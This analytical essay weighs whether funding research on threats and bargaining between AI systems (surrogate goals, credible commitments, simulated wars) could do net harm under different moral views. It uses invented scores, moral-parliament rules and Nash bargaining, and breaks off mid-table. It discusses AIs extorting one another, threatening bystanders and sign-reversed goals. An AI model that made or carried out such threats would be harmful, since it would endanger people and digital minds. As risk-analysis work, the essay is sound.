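- They could give a paper on commitments to the threatener in some simulated disputes and to the target in others, then compare how often targets concede and how often threateners attack.
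- They could ask teams that haven't seen an unpublished method to solve the same problem, which would give a rough idea of how soon others would find it.

Short experiments could miss some of the danger. The Center on Long-Term Risk considered studying long interactions between several models, because the models could lead each other into situations very different from those in which developers trained them to be safe. It also planned to model the effects of its own interventions to find out when they would help. Results from today's models may not hold for more capable ones, so a funder should keep a wider range of estimates than the experiments alone would suggest.

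Experiments of this kind would not reveal effects that nobody has thought of, but researchers could study how much those effects matter. DiGiovanni suggests testing forecasting methods in fields that differ in how often people have discovered important new considerations, to see which methods still work when such discoveries are common.

A funder could also count how often outside reviewers identify a harm that isn't already on its list. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* says that it is probably incomplete, but that people had known about every item on it, in principle, for several years. The fact that none of the items were new is weak evidence that new discoveries are becoming rarer. If reviewers of research on threats kept finding harms large enough to change the sign, the funder would have reason to keep its range wide, however precisely it had measured *p*.

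## Which ethical views would judge the same effects differently?

Fighting harms every party, and a safe Pareto improvement leaves every party at least as well off. But in DiGiovanni's definition, the parties are only the agents doing the bargaining. People, animals and other AIs also have to live with the deal, so someone concerned about them could object to research that helps AI systems avoid war.

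Governments have made bargains of this kind. At Munich in 1938, Britain, France, Germany and Italy avoided a war by agreeing that Germany could take the Sudetenland from Czechoslovakia, which was excluded from the talks. The four governments presumably preferred the deal to fighting that autumn. Czechoslovakia lost its border defences and, within six months, its independence. Two AIs could similarly settle a dispute by dividing up land, computing power or control over people who have no part in the talks.

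Outsiders can also gain from such a deal. If a war between AIs would kill everyone, people have a strong reason to want the AIs to reach a bargain, even one that ignores human interests.

Preventing a war also changes who is left afterwards. Suppose two AIs that don't care about people are about to fight. The war might kill everyone, or it might weaken both AIs so much that people regain control. A bargain might leave the two AIs in charge together permanently. People will disagree about whether to welcome that bargain, and some will still disagree even after they agree on everything that would happen.

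To separate disagreements about values from disagreements about facts, suppose everyone agrees on what a research programme would do. It would lead to fewer wars between AIs, but AIs would carry out more threats. It would also make one developer's AI better able to resist extortion and cause powerful AI to arrive somewhat earlier. No real grant is likely to have all of these effects, but each is possible.

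### The far future and people alive now

Many people who worry about advanced AI want the total welfare of everyone who will ever live to be as high as possible, with happiness adding to the total and suffering subtracting from it. Most of that total probably lies in the far future, so they care above all about whether civilisation survives and who controls it. They would welcome fewer wars between AIs mainly because a war could end civilisation. But if two AIs would otherwise fill the future with things of no value, they should prefer a war between those AIs that gave people a real chance to stop them.

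Whether people want an AI to resist extortion depends on what the AI would do with the resources it keeps. Resisting extortion is just as useful to an AI that serves a dictator as to one that serves everybody. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* warns that many safety efforts make a takeover by humans more likely relative to a takeover by AI, and that the human takeover might be worse.

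Someone who cares only about people alive now would judge some of these effects very differently from someone who adds up welfare over the long run. If AIs agreed to keep everybody alive and comfortable but took the far future for themselves, people alive now would lose little, yet someone who counts long-run welfare might call the deal the greatest loss in history. Someone who cares only about people alive now would also give almost no weight to a threat to create and torture digital minds a century from now.

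These two groups disagree most clearly about whether to get AI sooner. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose, very optimistically, that powerful AI would prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived. Getting it a year sooner would then save 60 million lives. If the rush also raised the chance that AI kills all 8 billion people alive by one percentage point, the expected loss would be 80 million lives. The expected loss would equal the gain at three quarters of a point, so an added risk of half a point would be worth taking for the sake of people alive now. For someone who counts the far future, it would be far too large a risk, because a year's delay would lose only about a billionth of a future that lasts a billion years.

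This disagreement matters a great deal for AI policy but much less for research on threats, because most of that research would probably speed up AI development by days at most.

### Rights and consent

On rights-based views, people have claims that others may not override just because the results would be better. It matters who does what to whom, and whether the people affected agreed to it. Someone with this view could condemn the Munich agreement even if it had kept the peace for a century. They would usually welcome fewer wars between AIs, since wars kill people who have done nothing to make themselves fair targets. But they would object if the AIs made peace by giving away other people's homes or freedom.

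Extortion wrongs its target even if the target pays at once and nobody gets hurt. Counting only the threats that AIs carry out therefore leaves out much of what is wrong with threats. Research that prevents attacks by making targets more willing to give in may also add to the injustice.

People who hold rights-based views would probably be the most enthusiastic about an AI that resists extortion, because its owner has a right to refuse and the blame for an attack falls mainly on the attacker. But they would object if the AI protected itself by threatening bystanders, as a country does when it aims nuclear weapons at cities to deter an attack. They would also object to AI arriving sooner if that exposed billions of people to serious danger without their consent, however large the expected benefits. Whether a funder does wrong by paying for research that somebody else misuses is a separate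 question about duties not to cause harm.

### If AI systems have interests of their own

AI systems may turn out to be moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* points out that this would make it much less valuable to prevent human extinction, and riskier to keep AIs under tight control. People can combine the belief that AIs are moral patients with any of the other views. Someone who adds up welfare would include that of AIs, and someone who believes in rights might extend some of those rights to them.

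The belief casts doubt on two methods that otherwise look harmless. A simulated war spares cities and their inhabitants, but if the simulation is detailed enough to contain minds that suffer, it only moves some of the suffering into a computer. If an AI can feel distress and is given a surrogate goal, such as a dislike of some pointless calculation, a threatener who runs that calculation hurts the AI.

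Designers may be able to avoid both problems. They could simulate only what decides who would win, such as supplies and weapons, and leave out the soldiers. They could also train an AI to respond to the harmless threat as it would to a real one, without giving it a goal whose frustration might distress it. But these precautions will seem necessary only to someone who considers the AI's interests.

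The same concern applies to an AI that resists extortion. A developer might bind a subagent to refuse every demand, whatever a threatener does to it, which could protect the developer very well but leave the subagent to suffer the harm. The earlier arrival of powerful AI is harder to judge. If AIs fare well, more of them will enjoy good lives sooner, but people will have had less time to find out whether AIs have interests and how to treat them.

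### Suffering-focused views

The Center on Long-Term Risk studies conflict between AI systems because it is concerned about s-risks, or risks of vast suffering. Among people with suffering-focused views, negative utilitarians count only suffering, while others also value happiness but would give up a lot of it to prevent severe suffering. Magnus Vinding, who proposed the graded rule for comparing ranges of value, has written a book arguing that preventing extreme suffering should take priority.

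Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* treats agents that threaten others as an important source of s-risks, whether they are attempting extortion or are caught up in an escalating conflict. A threatener looks for whatever its target most wants to avoid. If the target is an AI that cares about people, animals or digital minds, the most effective threat may be to make as many of them as possible suffer. Carrying out a single threat of this kind could cause more suffering than many wars, because the suffering would be deliberate, whereas in war it is mostly a by-product.

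Concern for potential victims can give others a reason to harm them. Brian Tomasik describes a human example on his website, Reducing Suffering. Some Buddhists buy captive animals to set them free, and this has grown into a trade in which hunters trap birds to sell to these buyers, then wait to catch them again after their release.

Someone with a suffering-focused view may want an AI to give in where a believer in rights would want it to refuse. Once a threatener has committed to attack if refused, refusing leads to suffering, though giving in encourages further threats. Surrogate goals appeal to people with this view because they could greatly reduce the suffering that follows a refusal.

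Peace between AIs is usually good on these views, but the strictest versions allow exceptions. A war that ended all life might involve less suffering than a peaceful expansion into space that filled other planets with miserable minds. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016) argues more generally that survival need not lead to utopia, and that futures where humans die out could differ enormously in how much suffering they contain.

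This is a poor reason to prefer war, though. *A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* sets aside a similar argument because an AI that replaced humans would most likely expand into space too. An AI that won a war would most likely do the same. Anyone who also gives weight to what other people want, as the Center says it does, has another reason not to welcome a war that kills them.

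Kaj Sotala and Lukas Gloor argue in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2017) that preventing s-risks is in the common interest of many value systems. This seems right about the suffering itself, since hardly anyone favours torture on a vast scale, but people may still disagree about how to prevent it. If a future would contain a billion happy people for every miserable one, only the strictest opponents of suffering would prevent the misery by ensuring that nobody lived.

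### Where the sign changes

| View | Fewer wars between AIs | More threats carried out | An AI better able to resist extortion | Earlier powerful AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare over the long run | Good, unless peace secures a worthless future | Bad, and disastrous if the future is at stake | Good if the AI has good aims | Bad if it adds even slightly to the risk of catastrophe |
| People alive now | Good if the wars would come in their lifetimes | Bad if the threats hurt them | Good if it deters threats, bad if refusals get people killed | Good if the added risk is small |
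| Rights | Good, unless outsiders pay for the peace | Bad, but successful extortion is bad too | Good, unless the AI endangers bystanders | Bad if it puts people in danger without their consent |
| AI interests count | Good, unless simulated wars contain suffering minds | Bad, including any harm to the AIs themselves | Good, unless the AI suffers for it | Unclear |
| Suffering-focused | Usually good | Possibly the worst effect of all | Good if it deters threats, very bad if refusals lead to extreme suffering | Probably bad, because it leaves less time to prevent s-risks |

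An increase in carried-out threats is the only effect that is bad in every row, though people disagree about how bad it is, depending on who gets hurt and how severely. Research that makes such threats rarer or less harmful should therefore have the broadest support, as long as it doesn't do so by helping extortion succeed. The other three effects can be good or bad even within a single row, often because of facts about the particular AIs. So a funder who knows only that a project will prevent wars can't tell whether people who care about the long run or about rights should support it.

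### Near misses

A suffering-focused funder may have the most to gain from this research, but also the most to fear from small errors in it. Tomasik uses "near miss" for an AI whose goals are almost, but not exactly, what people intended. An AI that developers have tried to give human values may create a great many minds, and a small mistake in those values could make their lives terrible, whereas an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips would have no reason to create minds for their own sake.

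In Tomasik's most extreme example, which he hopes is unrealistic, an AI contains a perfect description of human values, but an error reverses the sign, so the AI works to bring about whatever people would most hate. The result is worse the more accurately its developers described their values. In a milder example, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures, but it misunderstands happiness slightly and creates minds with severe mental illness. These minds would suffer far less intensely than the victims of the reversed AI, because nobody is trying to hurt them. If people had also taught the AI to value digital minds, it might create many more of these suffering minds, since computers may be able to support far more minds than biology can.

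Tomasik uses a simple calculation to show why this should particularly worry people who want to reduce suffering. Suppose that, by default, the future would contain a millionth of the maximum possible suffering. An AI that opposes suffering could at best remove that millionth, while the same AI with the sign of its goal reversed would create the maximum. Making the AI oppose suffering would then do more harm than good, on average, if the chance of a reversal were greater than about one in a million.

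Someone who wanted only to increase happiness would face much better odds, because happiness is also rare compared with what is possible. A reversed AI could destroy little of it, while one that worked could create an enormous amount. Tomasik jokes that this may be the only good argument for caring about happiness and ignoring suffering. He calls his calculation simplistic and does not conclude that concern for suffering does harm overall. He thinks this concern is valuable among people who research these questions, but is less sure that anyone should try to build it into an AI.

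Small errors sometimes produce the opposite of what people want. In 2016 John Podesta, chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fake security warning. Charles Delavan, a campaign aide, told a colleague that it was "a legitimate email", and hackers got into Podesta's account. Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". As Tomasik points out, a correct reply or complete gibberish would have done no damage. In 2019 a coding mistake at OpenAI reversed the training signal for a version of GPT-2, an early language model. The model learned to write sexually explicit text, which OpenAI had told its human raters to give low ratings.

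Surrogate goals could go wrong in a similar way. Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* names private information as one of the main obstacles, because the threatener and the target usually won't know exactly how attractive each possible threat is to the other side. Suppose a developer gives its AI a surrogate goal and, relying on that protection, makes the AI more stubborn. If a rival doubts that the AI really cares about the surrogate, it will threaten people instead of the surrogate. Because the AI will now refuse more often, more people will suffer than if the developer had done nothing.

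On the other hand, a surrogate goal might limit the damage if an error reversed an AI's goals. Like a threatener carrying out a threat, the AI would look for the most efficient way to bring about what its original goals ranked worst. If those goals ranked an hour of the pointless calculation as slightly worse than any suffering the same computers could produce in that time, the AI would spend its resources on the calculation. This would work only if the error reversed the surrogate goal along with the others.

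### Is almost right worse than entirely wrong?

Tomasik compares the danger of a near miss to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a tax raises no revenue at a rate of zero or 100 per cent and the most somewhere in between. With no research on giving AI human values, an AI's goals would have nothing to do with human ones, so the danger of a near miss would be almost zero. With perfect research, the danger would be zero. In between, it rises to a peak and then falls, so a little more research could increase or reduce the danger, depending on which side of the peak current research is on.

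One objection is that companies already want AI that does what their customers ask, and they train it on human writing and preferences whether or not safety researchers help them. An AI with completely alien goals may therefore never have been likely, in which case better research would mostly move AI away from the peak of harm. This is a strong reply to anyone who wants to abandon research on AI's goals altogether, but it doesn't show where the peak is. An AI that understands human values very well might be closer to it than one that understands them badly.

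Another objection is that a reversed sign would be so obvious that testing would catch it. The mistake at OpenAI was obvious to anyone who read the model's output. Language models also don't contain a formula for human values with a plus or minus sign in front of it. A mistake like Delavan's, easy to miss in several pages of written instructions to an AI, seems more plausible. Developers could prevent many such errors with routine checks, and Tomasik himself suggests having independent teams specify the same goals.

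He also doubts that near misses are worse than other failures overall. The AI that misunderstands happiness might still know that people abhor torture, and so avoid it. The paperclip AI would have no such inhibition, and might simulate creatures in agony if that helped it make paperclips. An AI that misunderstood human ideas about consciousness might also create far fewer conscious beings than one that understood them.

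Tomasik thinks research on how to avoid near misses is probably a better use of effort than either increasing or reducing alignment research in general. A suffering-focused funder could apply this to research on threats by asking what each method would do if it only partly worked. For example, if parties agree to accept the result of a simulated war and the loser breaks its word, they end up in the real war they would have fought anyway, unless the prospect of a simulation had led them to demand more.

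## How much should disagreement between views lower a grant's value?

A funder may find several moral views plausible, and a grant that looks excellent on one may look harmful on another. A robustness check tests whether a decision still looks good under different worldviews and assumptions. The funder lists the views it takes seriously and scores every option under each one, using negative numbers for harm. It then averages each option's scores, weighting each view by how likely the funder thinks it is to be right. Finally, it varies the scores and weights to see which changes would reverse the decision.

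Philosophers call this weighted average an option's expected choiceworthiness. MacAskill and Ord (2018) argue in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?* that people who are unsure about morality should choose the option with the highest average "when it is possible to do so".

### An illustrative grant

Suppose a research group wants money to study how AI systems could prove their commitments to one another. The funder can make an open grant, which lets the group publish all its results, or a restricted grant, under which reviewers read the results first and withhold the risky ones. It can also make no grant. The open grant would let more researchers build on the work, but it would also give threateners more help. All the credences and scores below are invented:

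| View | Credence | Open grant | Restricted grant | No grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare over the long run | 40% | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Suffering-focused | 20% | −4 | 3 | 0 |
| People alive now | 25% | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Rights | 15% | −3 | 1 | 0 |
| Expected choiceworthiness | | 3.25 | 3.0 | 0 |

The open grant gets 4 from the first view, −0.8 from the second, 0.5 from the third and −0.45 from the fourth, for a total of 3.25. It would get 4.5 if the funder counted only the positive scores, so the two negative scores cut its value by 1.25, or about 28 per cent.

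Views on which the grant does little good lower its value much more than views on which it does harm. A funder certain of the total-welfare view would value the open grant at 10. Most of the drop from 10 to 3.25 would remain even if no view counted the grant as harmful.

### What would change the decision?

The restricted grant is better than no grant on all four views, so no change in the credences can make refusing better. The grant may still not be a good use of money. If the funder could get 3.1 on the same scale by spending the money elsewhere, it should do that instead.

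The choice between the two grants is much less secure. If the funder raises its credence in the suffering-focused view to *s* and scales down the other three in proportion, the open grant is worth about 5.06 − 9.06*s*, while the restricted grant is still worth 3.0. The restricted grant is therefore worth more once *s* passes about 23 per cent. The open grant is worth 4.16 when *s* is 10 per cent and 1.44 when it is 40 per cent.

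Other small changes also make the restricted grant win. It wins if the funder's credence in the rights-based view rises above 20 per cent, or if its credence in the total-welfare view falls below about 37 per cent. With the original credences, it wins if the open grant's score for total welfare is 9.3 instead of 10, and nobody can score a research grant that precisely.

Changing one number at a time can also make a decision look more secure than it is, because a single fact may affect several scores. If threateners use published methods sooner than expected, the open grant will score worse on every view. Suppose its scores fall to 8, −6, 1 and −4. No score has dropped by more than 2, but the average is now 1.65, and the restricted grant is clearly better.

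The restricted grant's value depends on the review working. Suppose that a failed review would make the restricted grant turn out exactly as the open grant would have. If the chance of failure is *f*, the restricted grant is worth 1 − 4*f* on the rights-based view and 3 − 7*f* on the suffering-focused view. It becomes harmful on the first view if *f* is above 25 per cent, and on the second if *f* is above about 43 per cent. Whether every view favours the restricted grant over no grant therefore depends partly on how well reviewers can recognise risky results and keep them private.

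### Giving extra weight to harm

Some funders may want to avoid doing anything that a plausible view condemns. *Metanormative Methods*, a guide by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises donors, applies a rule called maximin to moral views. The rule is to choose the option whose lowest score on any view is highest. The lowest scores here are −4 for the open grant, 1 for the restricted grant and 0 for no grant, so a funder using maximin would choose the restricted grant without using the credences.

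Maximin ignores credences, which makes it simple but extreme. Suppose a funder has a 1 per cent credence in the suffering-focused view and none in the rights-based view, with the rest divided between the other two in the same proportions as before. The open grant is then worth about 6.8 and the restricted grant about 3.5, yet a funder using maximin would still choose the restricted grant. That funder could also reject the restricted grant if its value were even slightly below 0 on a view with a credence of one in a thousand.

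Rethink Priorities also describes averaging rules that give more weight to low scores. For example, a funder might multiply every negative score by *k* before averaging because it thinks doing harm is worse than failing to do an equal amount of good. The open grant is then worth 4.5 − 1.25*k*, so the restricted grant is worth more if *k* is above 1.2. If *k* is 2, the open grant is worth 2.0, about 56 per cent less than the 4.5 it would get from its positive scores alone.

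This seems more sensible than maximin, since it gives harm extra weight without letting the least plausible view determine the result. But the calculation doesn't show what *k* should be, so someone has to choose it. A funder who counts harm even a quarter more heavily than benefit has good reason to prefer the restricted grant here.

### Dividing money between worldviews

Large funders often avoid calculations of this kind by setting aside some money for each of several worldviews. Karnofsky argued for this approach in *Worldview Diversification* (2016), when he was at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He used "worldview" to include debatable beliefs about facts and methods as well as moral commitments.

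One of his examples compares campaigns to free hens from cages with a charity that prevents malaria. If a year of a hen's life matters as much as a year of a person's, the campaigns do about 10,000 times as much good per dollar. If hens don't suffer in a way that matters morally, the campaigns do no good. Averaging the two estimates could easily lead a funder to spend everything on hens, even if it thought the first was probably wrong.

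Karnofsky argued for dividing money among worldviews when a funder finds several highly plausible and putting everything into one would bring strongly diminishing returns. He imagined ten worldviews, one five times as good as each of the others, and supposed that spending ten times as much on a worldview does only twice as much good. If a tenth of the budget does 5 units of good under the best worldview and 1 under each of the others, spending the whole budget on the best does 10 units, while dividing it equally does 14.

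He also imagined people with different values making an agreement before they knew which of them would be rich. They might agree that whoever ended up with most of the money would spend some of it on causes the others cared about. This argument doesn't require a common scale for comparing different kinds of good.

Coefficient Giving's present policy, set out in *Worldview Diversification*, uses four broad worldviews, which focus on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and a concern for animals as well as people. Coefficient Giving generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview overall, and says it has no precise formula. In practice it supports several at once. Its *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) announced a $1 billion commitment to charities recommended by the evaluator GiveWell,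 and its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* describes expansion in those two fields.

This policy works best when projects that are good on one worldview are, at worst, a waste of money on another. Karnofsky was comfortable with the risk of backing a misguided worldview and accomplishing very little. But in these statements of the policy, neither he nor Coefficient Giving explains what to do when a grant that is good on one worldview does harm on another. In the illustrative case, the budget for total welfare could fund the open grant because the grant scores 10 on that view, even though it scores −4 on the suffering-focused view. A separate budget for reducing suffering might then have to pay to repair the damage.

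### Sempere's objection

A fixed division of money between causes can waste some of it, even when no grant does harm. In Sempere's *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, a funder gives each cause the same amount every year, although the opportunities change.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra $1 million would do 6 units of good for people or 2 for animals in the first year, and 2 for people or 6 for animals in the second. If the funder moves $1 million from animals to people in the first year and moves it back in the second, people gain 6 units and then lose 2, while animals lose 2 and then gain 6. Both end up 4 units better off than under fixed budgets, for the same total spending.

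Sempere thinks more elaborate versions of diversification could probably avoid this problem, for example by letting the worldviews trade. But the terms of a trade would depend on how hard each side bargained, which has little to do with how much good a grant does. He would prefer that funders estimate how much they value different outcomes relative to one another. He guesses that a foundation with tens of billions of dollars could develop much better estimates for less than $10 million.

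His objection holds for rigid yearly budgets, though Coefficient Giving's practice may be more flexible. His preferred solution is harder to apply to research on threats. He describes estimation for speculative work on the long-term future as "very rudimentary", and notes that such work could have no value or do harm. A funder can't decide how many units of animal welfare this research is worth without some idea of whether the research helps at all.

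### The Moral Parliament Tool

Rethink Priorities has built a free online Moral Parliament Tool for exploring these choices. Users choose a set of worldviews and give each one delegates in proportion to their credence in it. The tool scores 19 imaginary projects under each worldview, based on who benefits, when they live, what kind of good the project does and how risky it is. Users then pick a rule for turning those scores into a decision, and can change almost any of the inputs.

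The rule used to combine views greatly affects which projects get funded. Rethink Priorities used a 2019 survey of effective altruists to create a parliament in which about two thirds of the delegates were utilitarians and a quarter of those were negative utilitarians. Maximising expected choiceworthiness put the money into AI safety and the welfare of farmed shrimp. A ranked vote gave all the money to shrimp welfare, while approval voting spread it across many projects.

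Several of the tool's rules also disagree about the illustrative grant:

| Rule | How it decides | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| My Favorite Theory | Follows the view with the highest credence | Open |
| Expected choiceworthiness | Picks the highest weighted average | Open, by 3.25 to 3.0 |
| Ranked choice | Elects an option with most first preferences, after eliminations if needed | Open, with 65% of first preferences |
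| Approval voting, strict | Delegates approve anything worth at least 80% of their best option | Open, by 65% to 35% |
| Approval voting, lenient | Delegates approve anything worth at least 40% of their best option | Restricted, by 100% to 65% |
| Borda count | Scores each option by how many others each view ranks below it, minus how many it ranks above | Restricted, by 0.7 to 0.6 |
| Maximin | Picks the option with the highest lowest score | Restricted |

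The rules that select the open grant mostly depend on each view's first choice. The restricted grant does better when delegates can support a second choice. A funder could therefore get the answer it wanted by choosing the rule after seeing the scores. None of the rules leads to making no grant, and this agreement is better evidence than the result of any single rule.

The tool can also show how much a result depends on factual assumptions. One of its imaginary projects, the Cassandra Fund, tries to raise public concern about threats to humanity's survival so that governments pass safety laws. At first, it does poorly under most of the rules. When Rethink Priorities made its assumed effects ten times larger, many more worldviews strongly favoured it, and so did expected choiceworthiness, but approval voting still did not. By contrast, Rethink Priorities researchers said they had been struck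 by how well animal welfare projects held up across many kinds of uncertainty.

The tool lets a user enter the chance that a project backfires and does harm by accident, and a cautious worldview will then give that project a lower score. But it has no way to decide when harm on one view should stop a grant that other views favour. Its version of approval voting includes only options that spend the whole budget, because it assumes that more money for at least one project is always better. Delegates who think every listed project is harmful therefore can't vote to keep the money. A user could probably get round this by adding a project that does nothing.

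Another of the tool's rules gives each worldview's delegates a share of the budget to spend as they like, so they could fund a project that others consider harmful, as under simple diversification. A later version for healthcare, described by Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues in *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources*, leaves out the settings for backfire because few of the projects they studied carried much risk of it. That is reasonable for vaccines and rural midwives, but backfire is the main concern about research on threats.

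### Can scores on different views be compared?

Expected choiceworthiness makes sense only if the views' scores share a scale. In the example grant, a harm of 4 on the suffering-focused view has to be two fifths as important as a benefit of 10 on the total-welfare view. Coefficient Giving doubts that such comparisons are possible, because worldviews can differ on what kind of thing matters as well as how much it matters, though it admits that this position is controversial.

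The problem is serious here because small changes of scale reverse the result. If the funder multiplies every score on the suffering-focused view by 1.2, the ranking of the three options on that view stays the same, but the restricted grant now scores higher overall, at about 3.12 to 3.09.

One response is to rescale each view's scores so that the gap between its best and worst options is always 1. The restricted grant then scores higher, at about 0.45 compared with about 0.42 for the open grant. But the result depends on which options the funder considers. Suppose someone adds a reckless proposal that scores −100 on the suffering-focused view and 0 on the others. Nobody would choose it, but adding it shrinks the gap between the two grants on that view so much that the open grant scores higher again.

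Rethink Priorities suggests that closely related views may be easier to compare. The total-welfare and suffering-focused views both count severe suffering as bad, so a funder could use a fixed amount of it as a common unit. People could still disagree about how bad that amount is, but they would be disagreeing about something definite.

The rights-based view is harder to fit onto the same scale. Clatterbuck and colleagues point out that some views absolutely prohibit certain actions, and that subtracting a number from a project's value does not properly represent such a prohibition. If the open grant broke such a rule, its score of −3 would be misleading however carefully someone chose it. A funder would first have to decide whether paying for risky research can break such a rule.

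Comparing the views' scales isn't necessary when every view ranks two options the same way. This objection therefore doesn't defeat the claim that the restricted grant is better than nothing, but it does defeat the claim that the open grant is better than the restricted one.

### Who writes the list?

Whoever chooses the views can influence the result before anyone scores a grant. Suppose a funder is unsure of its credences and gives every view equal weight. With the four original views, the restricted grant scores 2.5 and the open grant 1.25. But if someone lists three slightly different versions of the total-welfare view, each with the same scores, the open grant wins by about 4.2 to 3.3. The funder can prevent this by dividing the credence it would have given the single view among the three versions.

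Leaving out a view can matter just as much. The illustrative list doesn't include the view that AI systems' own interests count. Suppose the funder gives that view a credence of 10 per cent, reduces its credences in the others proportionally, and scores the open grant at −1 and the restricted grant at 2 under the new view. The open grant then averages about 2.83 and the restricted grant 2.9, so the restricted grant now has the higher average, even though neither new score is extreme.

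An extreme view can overwhelm all the others. Rethink Priorities gives the example of a view on which cutting down a tree is as wrong as killing many people. Somebody who gives that view even a tiny credence may end up putting trees ahead of almost everything else. If a view with a credence of 1 per cent gave the open grant a score of −1,000, the grant's average would fall to about −6.8. An equally extreme positive score would make the grant look like an obvious choice.

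A funder can reduce these problems by writing down its list of views and its credences before it sees the scores, and by asking people who dislike the project which views are missing. It can also report the result with and without any extreme view, to show whether the decision depends on it. These steps don't ensure that the credences are correct. In the survey that Rethink Priorities used, about one in six respondents were utilitarians who leaned towards negative utilitarianism, and only 3.5 per cent were deontologists, who judge actions by duties and rules. But the number of people who hold a view doesn't show how likely it is to be true, and a survey of a different community would probably have given very different figures.

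Philosophers have also tried to find practical advice that holds up across many moral views. MacAskill (2019), in *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty*, argued that they had drawn their conclusions too simplistically. A funder should likewise be cautious about calling a grant robust just because it passes a check that uses four views and a few round numbers.

### Why not discount the whole field?

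Funders would need to repeat this exercise for each project on threats, rather than cut every project's estimated value by 28 per cent. That figure comes from invented scores for one grant, and other projects in the field may be much safer or much more dangerous.

The restricted grant has no negative scores, so the same method gives it no discount. If the funder cut its value by 28 per cent anyway, from 3.0 to about 2.2, it would turn the grant down for an alternative worth 2.5 and lose 0.5. Applying the discount to the open grant's 3.25 would also be a mistake, because that figure already includes the harm.

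A flat discount is also too lenient towards dangerous projects. Suppose a third version of the grant pays the group to release finished software for making threats credible, and scores 10, −20, 2 and −10. Its positive scores still add up to 4.5, so a 28 per cent discount leaves it worth about 3.25, but its expected choiceworthiness is −1. A discount of less than 100 per cent always leaves a positive value positive, so a funder who relied on a flat discount could never use it to identify a grant that should be refused because it does more harm than good.

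The reduction should therefore depend on what each project would produce and who could use it. It may be close to zero for a test of whether a model makes rash commitments, but it could be large for a practical method of proving commitments. For such a method, the funder should calculate the reduction separately for each way of releasing the results.

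## Should one moral view be able to veto a grant?

Averaging across moral views lets a large gain on one view make up for harm on another. In the illustrative case, the open grant has the highest expected choiceworthiness even though it scores −4 on the suffering-focused view and −3 on the rights-based view. A funder that finds this unacceptable could give each view it takes seriously a veto, rejecting any grant that counts as harmful on even one of them.

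The best-known version of a moral parliament doesn't give any single view a veto, even though delegates for different views have to reach a decision together.

### How the parliament decides

Bostrom suggested the moral parliament in 2006 and developed it with the philosopher Toby Ord. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes how it could work. As in Rethink Priorities' tool, the credence in each moral view determines how many delegates it has. The delegates negotiate, and may trade votes on one question for votes on another or propose new options. Then each delegate votes for one option.

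While they negotiate, the delegates believe that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance of winning equal to its share of the votes. A group with a tenth of the votes therefore expects to get its way a tenth of the time, which gives the majority a reason to offer it something. In fact the option with the most votes wins, so there is no chance of choosing something that nearly all the delegates oppose. Members of a real parliament would soon see through the trick, but Newberry and Ord can stipulate that imaginary delegates don't.

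Newberry and Ord imagine a woman called Kira choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. Of her 100 delegates, 40 count only human welfare and want the pie, which she would enjoy most. Another 30 also count the welfare of pigs but not clams, 10 count all animals, and 20 follow a rule against eating pork. Few would choose the curry first, but none strongly objects to it, so Newberry and Ord think the parliament would probably settle on it.

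In the illustrative case, 65 of 100 delegates prefer the open grant and 35 prefer the restricted one. If these are the only options and the parliament has nothing else to decide, neither side has anything to offer the other. The open grant wins, and the delegates who consider it harmful cannot stop it.

### How bargaining can create a veto

A moral view gets a veto when the delegates have to agree and their negotiations can fail. *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies the Nash bargaining solution to moral views. It starts from a disagreement point, which is the outcome if the delegates reach no agreement. An option can win only if it is at least as good as the disagreement point on every view, so the delegates for any view, however few, can block an option that is worse on that view than no agreement.

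The Nash solution is the remaining option with the largest product of the views' gains over the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt raise each view's gain to the power of the credence in that view before multiplying.

Suppose failing to agree means making no grant, so the disagreement point is 0 on all four views. The suffering-focused and rights-based delegates then block the open grant. The restricted grant scores 5 on the total-welfare view, 3 on the suffering-focused view, 1 on the people-alive-now view and 1 on the rights-based view, so its product is 5^0.4 × 3^0.2 × 1^0.25 × 1^0.15, or about 2.4. Making no grant gives a product of 0, so the restricted grant wins. The model also allows lotteries between options, but adding a small chance of the open grant would lower the product.

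This method doesn't require a common scale. In the weighted average, multiplying the suffering-focused scores by 1.2 was enough to make the restricted grant win. Here, multiplying them by 1,000 wouldn't change the ranking, because every option's product would grow by the same factor.

### What happens if nobody agrees?

The bargaining is imaginary, so no fact about the world settles what would happen if it failed. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt accept this, as does Plant (2022) in *Wheeling and dealing*. Someone has to choose that outcome, called the disagreement point, and the choice determines which grants the delegates can block.

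A lottery could decide instead, with each view's chance of winning equal to the funder's credence in it. The winning delegates would choose their favourite option, so the open grant would have a 65 per cent chance and the restricted one 35 per cent. The lottery's expected value is 8.25 on the total-welfare view, −1.55 on the suffering-focused view, 1.65 for people alive now and −1.6 on the rights-based view.

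The suffering-focused and rights-based delegates would still block the open grant, because −4 and −3 are worse than what they expect from the lottery. But the other delegates would now block the restricted grant, which is worth only 5 and 1 to them. They would also block the option of making no grant, for the same reason. Neither version of the grant passes, and the Nash solution is the lottery.

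Greaves notes in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty* that this always happens when there are only two options and the disagreement point is a lottery. (Making no grant is a third option here, but every view ranks it below the restricted grant.) If someone is 90 per cent sure that eating meat is fine and slightly prefers it, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is seriously wrong, then under the model they should take a 90 per cent chance of eating meat, however serious the wrong would be.

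Other disagreement points give different results for the illustrative grant:

| If the delegates don't agree | What some of them can block | Nash solution |
|---|---|---|
| There is no grant | The open grant | The restricted grant |
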